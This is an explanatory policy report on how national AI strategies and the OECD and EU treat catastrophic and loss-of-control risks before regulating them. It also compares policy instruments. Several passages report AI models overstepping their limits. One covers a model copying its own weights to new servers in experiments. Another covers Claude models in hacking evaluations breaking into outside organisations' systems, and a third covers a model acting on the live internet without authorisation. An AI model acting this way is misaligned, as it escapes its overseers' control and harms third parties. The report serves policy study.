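# How national AI strategies handle catastrophic and loss-of-control risks before they are regulated

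## What is a postulated risk, and what can a government do about one?

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence. It sets aims and spending but does not itself bind companies. Strategies also name dangers, some of which have not yet happened on the scale that officials fear. A government that names such a danger then has to decide whether to act before the damage occurs, and how.

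AI could cause at least four harms of this kind. The software that drives a car may misjudge traffic and injure or kill someone. Hospitals, banks and public offices may come to depend on a few AI models, so that one fault or one company's decision disrupts them all at once. AI may take over so much paid work that many people lose their jobs faster than they can find new ones. People may also lose control of an AI system, meaning they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, although officials and researchers have competing definitions.

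Governments have gone much further with some of these harms than with others. Several places already have binding rules for self-driving cars, while other harms get little more than a paragraph in a strategy. Comparing harms suggests explanations besides the size of the danger, such as whether anyone could count the harm or whether an agency already had authority over the product. Someone who looked at only one harm might miss these.

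Some risks arise without a faulty product to regulate. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes risks that come from what a system can do from risks that come from its interaction with society. Its example is software that advises judges on bail. Any racial bias in the training data will carry into the software's advice, which is a capability risk. Judges might also rely on the software so much that the public stops trusting the courts, which is an interaction risk. An engineer can look for the fault in a car that misreads a junction, but mass job loss could come from models that work exactly as intended, so inspecting the models would not reveal it.

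### Models, agents and compute

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Many models do one job, like playing chess, but a single general-purpose model can write, translate and program. The EU's 2024 AI Act defines general-purpose models as those that perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, so on a plain reading it doesn't cover a very capable model that never leaves the laboratory.

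A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though where the frontier begins is partly a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed amount of computation, because the boundary moves as the technology does. Some laws instead apply legal duties to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

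An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage that has already happened, while a hazard is something that could cause it. Two officials at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, used this distinction to write working definitions for AI. Their paper, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses.

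The AI Act and the OECD both define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion poses a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area, even though the chemicals are the same. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. If an accident that would kill 50 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 0.05 deaths a year.

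Calculating a risk requires a probability, and often nobody has one. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew a distinction that policy writers still use. He kept the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can assemble such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". A fire insurer deals in risk because, with a hundred thousand policies, it knows roughly how many houses will burn, even though it can't tell which ones. There are no comparable statistics on societies that have built very capable AI.

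Knight found it hard to imagine a sensible person treating any one gamble as wholly isolated, since similar gambles recur over a lifetime. The only exception he allowed was a decision that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large harm, puts a society in that position. The insurer's method then fails because there is no record from which to estimate the odds and there may be no later gambles in which to recover.

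Government documents use "risk" for both of Knight's categories, risk and uncertainty, so readers have to check each time whether the odds are known. Crashes per million miles can be counted, so figures for self-driving cars are being collected, but any probability given for loss of control is someone's judgement.

### A definition and three hard cases

A postulated risk is a harm that an official document describes as possible but that nobody has observed on the scale feared. Calling a risk "postulated" does not imply that the harm is likely or unlikely. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) sorted the dangers described in 86 academic documents into 13 categories, including loss of control, economic disruption and concentration of power. They too deliberately avoided judging how plausible the dangers were.

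Recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that Uuk and colleagues reprint, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible dangers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, reviews some evidence for this. In one experiment, a model copied code and weights to new servers when given the opportunity. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model does, and the researchers had presented these to the model as its own. In research up to December 2025, such behaviour appeared in rudimentary form in laboratories but not consistently in real use, and the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Self-copying is therefore more than pure speculation, but it still counts as a postulated risk because a copy made inside a test harms nobody.

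The events of summer 2026 are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models, during tests of their hacking ability, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic explained in September that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. By then the company had found a fourth case, which its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a wider search of 481 million found no more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet,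 using access that the testers had deliberately granted.

By Perset and Aranda's definitions, the break-ins probably count as incidents, since they intruded on other people's systems. They are also hazards, since they could lead to something larger. But loss of control on the scale that governments fear is still postulated, because these were test runs that ended, and Anthropic found the first three by reading transcripts afterwards. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give the odds of such a loss of control, because that fraction describes past models in one company's records and the worry is about future models.

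Criminals already use fake images, voices and videos made with AI for fraud and blackmail, so these fakes are not a postulated risk. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% (roughly 350 people) said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. There is little systematic data on how often such things happen or how badly they hurt people. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and victims of fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment. If a ministry takes the lack of figures to mean that the harm has not happened, it will commission a study when the problem needs policing.

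All three verdicts depend on the words "on the scale feared", and a document can be vague about that scale. Bengio and colleagues found early signs of weaker demand for junior workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing, but no effect on overall employment. That is far from mass job loss, but if a strategy never defines "mass", nobody can tell when job losses have reached that level.

Sources define the largest harms in different ways. Perset and Aranda define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. Allen and colleagues call a risk catastrophic if it could overturn the whole structure and survival of a community, and existential if it could do the same to humanity. Some laws instead use a number of deaths or a monetary amount of damage. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale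 risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, while Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of AI's spread through society, including job loss.

### Documents that bind and documents that do not

A strategy can name any of these harms without obliging anyone to act. A statute is a binding law that a legislature passes. In most countries, a regulation is a detailed binding rule that a ministry or agency issues under a statute. In the EU, a regulation is a law that applies directly in every member state, such as the AI Act.

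A technical standard specifies how to build, test or manage something. Committees of engineers and other specialists usually write these standards. Following one is optional by default, but a law or contract can attach legal consequences to doing so. Under the AI Act, for example, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes and can usually rewrite. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025. These documents set out the precautions a company will take once its models reach a stated level of capability. A few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of this practice by law.

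### The instruments

Policy instruments are the tools a government uses to change behaviour, and they differ mainly in when they apply. An ex ante rule applies before any harm occurs, while liability applies afterwards. Each instrument has weaknesses when the harm has not yet happened.

| Instrument | What it does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Liability rule | Makes whoever is responsible for a harm pay for it. | After the harm |
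| Standard | Sets a common way to build, test or manage a system. | Before |
| Licence | Forbids an activity until a regulator has approved it. | Before |
| Tax | Raises the cost of an activity, and brings in money that a government can spend on its effects. | While the activity goes on |
| Ban | Outlaws a product or a use altogether. | Before |
| Reporting duty | Obliges companies to tell an authority about incidents, near misses or test results. | Before and after |
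| Research programme | Pays people to find out how likely or how preventable a harm is. | Before |
| Trigger rule | Fixes in advance which action must follow a stated measurement or event. | When the trigger occurs |

Even a reporting duty depends on how "incident" is defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm, which includes what the OECD calls a hazard. Under this wider definition, a company has to report near misses as well.

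One law can combine several policy instruments. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* divides the uses of AI under the Act into four tiers: prohibited, tightly regulated, subject to transparency duties, and largely unregulated. The rules get stricter as the risk rises, according to *Risk levels* by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, so an email spam filter faces almost none.

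That principle assumes someone can rank the risks. The World Internet Conference instead matches the response to the type of harm. It recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and long-term monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up slowly, such as those on employment. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before release, thresholds set in advance, and a way to shut the system down. A government can apply this scheme without knowing how likely a harm is, but it still has to judge which type of harm it faces.

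### Five stages of treatment

A government's response to a risk can be ranked on a scale of five stages: naming the risk, studying it, monitoring it, imposing a legal duty that covers it, and enforcing that duty. Countries may be at different stages for the same risk, and governments do not always go through the stages in order.

The least demanding thing a government can do about a postulated risk is name it. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, named issues of control among the risks of frontier AI but imposed no duties on companies. Another response is to study the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, includes a separate heading for research on assessing loss-of-control risk.

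Monitoring means collecting evidence continuously, as the OECD does with its AI Incidents Monitor, a database it builds from public sources. Many governments are weak at this. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

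A company has a legal duty once it must do something or break the law. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Enforcement begins when an authority acts on a duty, which can be years after the duty takes effect. California enforced its rules on self-driving cars in October 2023, when its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

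## What do national AI strategies say about risks that have not materialised?

More than 60 countries had published a national AI strategy by 2025, according to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025). These documents deal mostly with skills, research, data and getting companies to use AI, which leaves less room for harms that have not happened yet. In recent documents from Canada and India, the government usually responds to such risks by funding research or promising to review the law.

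### What the comparative studies can show

Several research teams have compared national AI strategies, but none set out to record what they said about future harms. One comparison covered 31 strategies published between 2017 and 2021. The researchers marked every passage about what the government would do, sorted the passages into thirteen functions, and grouped those under three roles of the state: development, control and promotion. All 31 strategies covered human capital, meaning education, training and attracting talent. Regulation appeared in 24 and national security in eight.

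The thirteen functions don't include preventing large-scale harm, so these counts can't show how many governments had thought about it. A warning about loss of control would have been counted under regulation, ethics or research, depending on what the government proposed to do. The newest strategy in the sample dates from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

That comparison found that EU countries leaned towards control, while Britain, the United States and Ireland leaned towards promotion and left the lead to private companies. The division is less clear in a larger comparison from 2026. Antoine and Chalmers's *How countries write their AI futures* scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. It grouped France and Germany with Canada, Saudi Arabia and South Korea.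 Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Sweden were in a second cluster with the United States, Australia and Britain, which puts more weight on delivering growth and services. In a third cluster, which includes China, Japan and India, economic and public-sector themes dominate, and ethics and regulation get no special emphasis. A small fourth cluster, which includes Finland and the United Arab Emirates, covers all eight themes only lightly.

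Eight themes are too coarse to show how strategies treat future harms. A high score on regulation could come from a plan to license frontier models or from a plan to revise copyright law. A government can score well on the workforce theme with a training programme, even if it has not considered mass unemployment. The results also depend on which document is used for each country. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 AI Action Plan for the United States, and note that the country's legislative recommendations of March 2026, a thinner text, would have put it elsewhere on their map.

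Azin and Zandhessami examined whether governments connect their aims to foresight and to policy instruments, a question that bears more directly on risks that have not materialised. Foresight means organised ways of thinking about the future, such as writing scenarios, scanning for early signs of change, or questioning experts in several rounds. A ministry might use these methods to learn about a harm for which there are no statistics. They set out aims, foresight methods and instruments in matrices and looked for links. Aims about economic competitiveness tended to come with money for innovation, while ethical aims often lacked matching rules.

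The paper describes its sample only as "15-20 national AI strategies", so readers cannot tell how common the mismatch is. A more useful finding may be one it cites from earlier research on technology foresight in general. In several European countries, foresight exercises changed which research governments funded but had little effect on regulation. If AI follows that pattern, a government may foresee a danger clearly and still respond only by funding research.

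Strategies can also use alarming language without naming a harm. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, analysed the emotional language of 22 European strategies, watched three committees draft such documents over six months, and conducted three interviews. The drafters used rhetoric deliberately, and the finished texts combined fear or anxiety with hope to create a sense of urgency. But the fear may be of falling behind other countries, which is a reason to adopt AI faster. Bucher and colleagues did not measure what readers felt or trace what they did afterwards, so the study does not show whether frightening passages led to safeguards.

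### Counting the risks themselves

Two projects have counted risks directly, though mostly in laws, standards and company policies rather than national strategies. The larger is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*. The team had an AI model judge how well each of more than 1,000 documents covered a standard list of risks. The documents came from a 23 March 2026 snapshot of AGORA, an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

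The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the documents most often covered security flaws in AI systems, poor capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. "Governance failure" also ranked near the top, but the team warns that this result is unreliable because the model handled the category poorly. The least covered risks included the centralisation of power, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, and interactions between AI agents.

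The archive consists mostly of American documents, many of them federal proposals that never became law, and the team says the pattern does not represent the world. The model was also checked against little human judgement at the start. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which the researchers chose their model by comparing five candidates with six human reviewers on six documents. The model has a known tendency to count a document as covering a risk whenever it contains governance language, so the true coverage of the neglected risks is probably even lower than the reported figures.

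In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) hand-scored 21 well-known instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and AI companies' safety policies. An instrument scored 0 if it never mentions a risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it contains specific provisions, and 3 if it backs those provisions with audits, penalties or other enforcement. Franklin used 29 risk subcategories in eight broad domains. Of the instrument-domain pairs, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3.

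The domain that Franklin calls "alignment and control", which covers the most speculative harms, had the highest average score, at 1.04, and the economic domain had the lowest, at 0.30. Company policies account for some of this difference. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control but only 0.3 on economic risks. The AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control. These are one person's scores for a hand-picked set of instruments, and a set with fewer company policies could change the order.

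Still, both projects found that economic harms get some of the least coverage, even though they used different documents and methods. Their explanations are also similar. Franklin thinks attention goes to risks that a document's writers already have tools to address, with safety tests and disclosure as examples of such tools. The MIT team suggests that coverage may depend on how easily a risk fits existing regulatory concepts. Neither has tested the idea. If it is right, though, a short passage on a harm is poor evidence that officials think the harm is small, because they may have no agency or law to deal with it.

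### Two recent documents: Canada and India

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) says the strategy "makes security and safety paramount". The strategy document, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), puts protection first among six "pillars" and states that "the risks of AI are real". The risks described in its chapter on protection are already present: automated decisions about hiring, lending and healthcare, deepfakes, and the exposure of personal data. The chapter's only promise that looks much further ahead is that Canada will work with frontier AI companies to protect people and critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". The chapter does not mention loss of control.

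In a passage on why Canadians have been slow to adopt AI, the government reports that half of them regard it as a threat to humanity. It presents this as a sign of low trust, which it says holds back adoption along with low literacy, and does not discuss whether the fear is justified.

The Canadian strategy's safety funding is C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. A programme for artists and other creators who use AI gets the same amount. The government also promises new privacy and online safety laws, but sets no date for either. It does have a target date for AI adoption, with the share of businesses using AI meant to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034.

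India's ministry for electronics and information technology appointed a committee in July 2025 to draft the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Government of India, 2025), which the government released that November. One of the seven principles in the guidelines, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution, other things being equal. India generally regulates the uses of AI through the agencies that already oversee each sector, and does not regulate the underlying technology. The committee concludes that India does not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks".

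The Indian document covers risks further in the future than Canada's chapter on protection does. In a passage on foresight, the committee warns that advanced AI systems may set up covert ways of communicating, or work together in ways that "cause disruptive loss of control". It asks for monitoring standards, audit trails (records for reconstructing what a system did) and a human in the loop at critical decision points. It also recommends scenario planning and simulation exercises.

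These ideas fit poorly with another of the committee's recommendations, a risk assessment framework for India based on "empirical evidence of harm". That basis is sensible for deepfakes or biased lending software, because investigators can collect cases. A harm that has not happened leaves no such evidence, so a framework built strictly on that basis would rate its risk as zero. The scenario exercises could make up for the missing evidence, but only if officials give imagined cases some weight when they assess risks.

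### How strategies treat a risk

In a national AI strategy, a government can leave a risk out, mention it without proposing any action, assign it to an institute, promise a review, or rely on existing laws. Most strategies use more than one of these approaches.

Strategies that don't mention a risk are the hardest to interpret, because officials may have judged the risk too unlikely, left it to the defence ministry, or never discussed it. It is easier to spot when a strategy names a risk without acting on it. For instance, India's overview lists "systemic risks" among the dangers of AI but doesn't explain there what such a risk would look like. Naming a risk in this way gives no official a task, but it can still be useful, since a later minister or a court can cite the passage as proof that the government knew about the risk.

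Assigning a risk to an institute creates a task, but institutes with similar names work on different risks. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Because budgets are limited, these choices determine which risks a government will learn about early, but not who acts on the findings. In India, the safety institute provides technical expertise and sector regulators keep the enforcement powers. That works for software that approves loans, because the central bank supervises the lender. But a general-purpose model that escapes its operator's control doesn't belong to any one sector, and the committee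 notes that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies.

A promise to review the law commits a government to very little unless it comes with a date and a list of laws. India's committee does give some examples, including the act that bans using prenatal scans to choose a child's sex. Someone could use AI models that analyse radiology images to find out the sex of a foetus, so the committee wants officials to check whether the act still covers the practice. A lawyer can do that because the harm, the statute and the people who might break it are all known.

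Existing law works best in the same conditions. India's committee notes that the country's Information Technology Act and criminal code already apply to people who impersonate others with deepfakes. It is much less clear which law a prosecutor would use if an AI system acted against its operator's instructions and caused harm that no person intended. Ordinary liability law might make the company pay afterwards, but the committee finds that India has yet to settle how to divide liability between developers and deployers of AI systems.

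Canada and India each use several of these treatments, depending on the harm. The table shows the stage each government promises to reach for each harm, on the scale from naming a risk to enforcing a duty. Deepfakes, which are not a postulated risk, are included for comparison.

| Country and risk | What the document offers | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: security threats from advanced AI | Model evaluations by the AI Safety Institute, cooperation with frontier companies | Studied |
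| Canada: effects on jobs | Measurement by the national statistics office | Monitored |
| Canada: reliance on foreign computing | A supercomputer and other domestic infrastructure | Named, with spending |
| India: loss of control | Recommended monitoring standards, audit trails, human checks and scenario exercises | Named, with study recommended |
| India: deepfakes | Information technology law and the criminal code | Legal duty |

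The row on foreign computing doesn't fit the scale well. The scale measures how far a government has bound others, so it undercounts what a government does with its own money. Canada is spending heavily to reduce its dependence on foreign computing, which is more than studying it, but no company has to do anything differently.

The United States has also preferred voluntary measures. CEPA's *How — and who — should govern AI?* describes President Trump's executive order on AI as mostly voluntary, but says it could lead to more government review of models. Antoine and Chalmers's comparison places Australia in a cluster with the United States and Japan in another with India. These groupings do not show whether Australia or Japan has a plan for any of the four harms.

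### The OECD's list of future risks

The OECD has tried to give governments a common list of future risks. Its Expert Group on AI Futures used research, discussion and a survey of its members to identify 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and the OECD planned a report that would cut each list to ten (OECD, 2024). That report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, came out in November 2024. Its ranking reflects what the experts thought most important and does not measure how likely each harm is.

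The ten priority risks, as the OECD's *AI's potential futures* sets them out, are these:

- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation and disinformation
- races between companies or countries that put speed before safety
- AI systems whose objectives do not match human intentions
- concentration of power in a few companies and countries
- incidents and disasters in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
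- governments' inability to keep up with the technology
- opaque systems that make it hard to hold anyone accountable
- worsening inequality

All four harms that concern this report appear in the OECD's text, but not all of them are listed as risks. Traffic accidents come under incidents in critical systems, and dependence on a few suppliers comes under the concentration of power. The closest item to loss of control is the one on mismatched objectives, which gives the example of a recruitment tool that repeats past discrimination and mentions "possible catastrophic consequences" at the end of the paragraph. Large-scale job loss is not one of the ten risks, but it appears among the recommended policies, where the OECD asks governments to prepare workers for disruption and to think more about scenarios in which very advanced AI displaces labour and fundamentally changes wages and employment.

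The OECD also describes the ten future risks on the list as "present today". Some, like disinformation, plainly are, but others are present only in a mild form. A biased recruitment tool and an AI system that nobody can stop may both have the wrong objective, but a government could deal with every recruitment tool in the country and be no better prepared for a system that nobody can stop. A ministry that works through the list item by item could easily miss this difference between the mild and severe forms of a risk.

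The OECD finds that regulation struggles to keep up with AI and can leave companies and the public unsure who is liable for harm. It wants clearer liability rules, bans on the most harmful uses, disclosure by developers, risk management throughout a system's life and more money for safety research. It also wants governments to invest in foresight, because some trends would be difficult or impossible to reverse later. Canada's C$50 million for its institute is in line with the call for safety research, and India's committee proposes liability that varies with a company's function, the level of risk and the care it took. The Canadian and Indian documents both defer the rules themselves, which are the hardest part.

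### Protection without rules

Critics of Canada's strategy concentrated on that delay. In *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), the National Union of Public and General Employees complains that the government mentions legislation in several areas without giving a timetable or saying what the laws would contain. The union wants rules in place before new systems arrive, "not after serious damage has been done".

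The union has its own interests, and much of its statement is about collective bargaining and public ownership. But others with different interests also found the strategy short on detail. Darpan Magazine (2026), in a news summary, called it "light on timelines and details". Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *AI Governance at Last*, a law firm's paper, cites the law professor Michael Geist, who titled his comment "AI for All, Details to Follow".

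Even if a strategy is not supposed to contain rules, it can commit a named minister to introduce a bill by a certain date. Canada's government set a 2034 target for AI adoption, so it could also have set a date for legislation.

NUPGE also thinks the government assumes that AI will live up to the hype. It argues that a good strategy would prepare for every scenario, including disappointing technology and problems that nobody has foreseen. People who worry about very capable AI could agree that it is a mistake to plan for a single expected future, even though they would disagree with the union about which future is likely.

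Governments give several reasons for holding back on regulation. India's committee argues that existing laws can deal with many of the risks, that the country's regulators have limited capacity, and that heavy requirements would burden a young industry. It wants flexible frameworks that officials review periodically, and says some voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures. Canada's government praises a tradition of regulation that governs AI "without smothering innovation", and says it will have to adapt its plans as the technology changes.

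The argument from existing law is more convincing for deepfakes than for loss of control. Whether regulation would burden a young industry depends on which companies it covers. A rule that covered only the few companies training the largest models would impose no direct costs on a small Indian software firm, although the firm might be affected indirectly if those models became more expensive or were released later.

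The case for waiting is stronger when nobody yet knows what a good rule would require. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* defends research on the grounds that clearer concepts and better measurements reduce the danger of both overreacting and doing nothing. But this justifies a delay only if the research is under way and someone is required to act on the results.

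Official summaries can make a cautious approach sound stricter than it is. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office, said that India's AI guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But the guidelines encourage compliance through voluntary measures and add that further obligations "may apply in specific contexts". Any prohibition would have to come from legislation. The committee's action plan provides for new laws "based on emerging risks and capabilities", but lists them among the long-term tasks, after the voluntary commitments, the common standards and the AI incident reporting system.

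## Why is it hard to choose an instrument for a harm that is not yet present?

India's committee wants to base new laws on risks as they emerge, but by then the technology may be hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can still change its course but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

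A technology becomes hard to control once companies have invested in it and users have changed their habits, because both then resist having it taken away. Collingridge thought competition made this worse, because rivals put all their effort into improving the same approach and stop looking for alternatives.

The rest of the argument favors decisions that do limited harm if they turn out to be wrong. Someone who can't predict what it would cost to fix a mistake should prefer options with low fixed costs, and many small units over a few large ones, even at the loss of some economies of scale. A hospital should therefore keep the ability to switch between AI suppliers and avoid rebuilding its records around one model. The same applies to policy instruments, since a government can repeal a reporting duty more easily than it can dismantle a licensing agency.

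Societies have controlled risky technologies, although the dilemma, taken literally, would make that impossible. Collingridge's leading example was nuclear power, which Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial democracies went on to manage well. The expected number of radiation deaths among the public is about zero for both Three Mile Island (1979) and Fukushima (2011). For Chernobyl (1986) it is about 4,000, plus roughly 35 deaths soon after the accident. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Engineers never fully understood how a reactor might fail, but they built in several layers of protection, and there were few enough plants to supervise closely. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge a technology whose worst accidents are rare.

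Parson also separates new technologies from new ways of causing harm. Self-driving cars are new, but they cause harm through collisions, which police, hospitals and insurers already know how to record. Regulators have had much more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by refrigerants that everyone had thought harmless. Loss of control would also be a new mechanism. Mass job loss belongs to another difficult group, harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, because employers decide whether to dismiss workers or give them other tasks.

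Genus and Stirling collect further criticisms. One is that the dilemma treats technology and society as separate, when funders, engineers and users shape a technology as it develops. Collingridge replied that the story of a technology obviously includes its social side. A more damaging criticism is that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to influence it but never explained how to identify them in advance or give them any power. Loss of control might affect everyone, so a regulator would have no obvious list of people to consult.

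### What each instrument needs

Different policy instruments require different kinds of knowledge, so ignorance is not the single obstacle described in the dilemma. The table compares what a government must know or have before it can use each instrument, and how much of this is available for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of harm.

| Instrument | What it needs | Crash of a self-driving car | Loss of control |
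|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A victim, a provable cause and a defendant who can pay | Usually available | The largest harms would bankrupt the defendant |
| Design standard | A design known to be safe | Available for some parts, such as brakes | None for very capable models |
| Performance standard | An outcome that someone can measure | Crashes per million miles | No agreed measure |
| Licence | A test that separates safe from unsafe | Road trials | Partial tests of dangerous capabilities |
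| Tax | An estimate of the damage | Possible from crash statistics | Guesswork |
| Ban | An object that a law can define | Driverless cars on public roads | Disputed |
| Disclosure | Someone who can understand a report and act on it | A road safety agency | Safety institutes, which usually lack the power to act |

Liability takes two main forms. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than it should have. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that a court applying strict liability only has to observe the harm, but a court applying negligence must also work out how much care was right and how much the company took. Nobody knows how much care is right for a model more capable than any before it, so negligence depends on the same missing knowledge as a design standard.

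In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) uses that gap to argue against detailed safety rules. He claims that no set of rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability would guarantee safety. He is probably right about guarantees, but this is a weaker argument against partial precautions, such as requiring a company to protect its model weights from theft, and Weil accepts that some rules would be worth their cost. Even a global ban would require someone to measure capability well enough to tell which models were above the limit.

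A ban on a loosely defined technology can also fail to stop the work it was meant to stop. Parson counts AI among the technologies whose single name covers many different capabilities. Parson also notes that researchers easily got around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, because newer methods fell outside the wording of the statute.

Licences depend on tests that may not exist yet. Omaar and Castro (2024) argue in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* that officials can't decide which AI tools for designing biological molecules a regulation should cover until someone develops ways to evaluate the tools' dangerous capabilities. A performance standard has a similar weakness when the outcome is rare. If officials counted catastrophes, they would learn that a company had failed the standard only after one had happened, so in practice they would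 have to set the standard for something else that they hoped would predict a catastrophe.

A tax needs a unit to charge for. Weil contrasts AI with carbon dioxide. Each ton of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount to the danger, so a government can estimate the damage per ton and charge for it. AI development has no comparable unit. A tax on training compute would be easy to collect, but two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

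A disclosure rule seems to require the least knowledge, because the government doesn't have to decide in advance what is safe. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one of the four break-ins by its models. The authority that receives a report must also have staff who understand it and the power to act on it.

### Shavell's four conditions

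Governments often have to choose between liability and regulation, or decide how much to rely on each. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations. Regulation is more attractive when:

- the authority knows more about the risk than the people who create it
- those people could not pay in full for the harm
- they might never face a lawsuit
- regulation would not cost much more to administer than liability

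Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this pattern, with courts mostly handling ordinary accidents and regulation covering serious hazards to health and the environment.

Frontier AI companies know their models better than any agency does, which is an argument for liability and one of Weil's main reasons for preferring lawsuits to rules. But they may know little more than the government about how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. An authority can also compare several companies, each of which sees mainly its own models.

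Whether a company can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the harm. A large company can compensate the victim of a car crash but not the victims of a catastrophe, so inability to pay favours regulation only for the largest harms.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit also varies with the type of harm. Someone hit by a car usually knows it and can often identify who was responsible. A worker whose employer buys software and then cuts the job generally has no claim against the software's developer. Weil describes a less direct case in which Meta publishes a model that anyone can download, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's next system causes harm. Meta contributed to that harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable.

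Administrative costs could favour either liability or regulation. Liability costs nothing to administer until harm occurs, as Shavell pointed out in 2008, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. But once a case starts, legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar the victim receives. Regulation could be fairly cheap if it covered only the few companies training frontier models, but not if the regulator had to inspect every business using AI.

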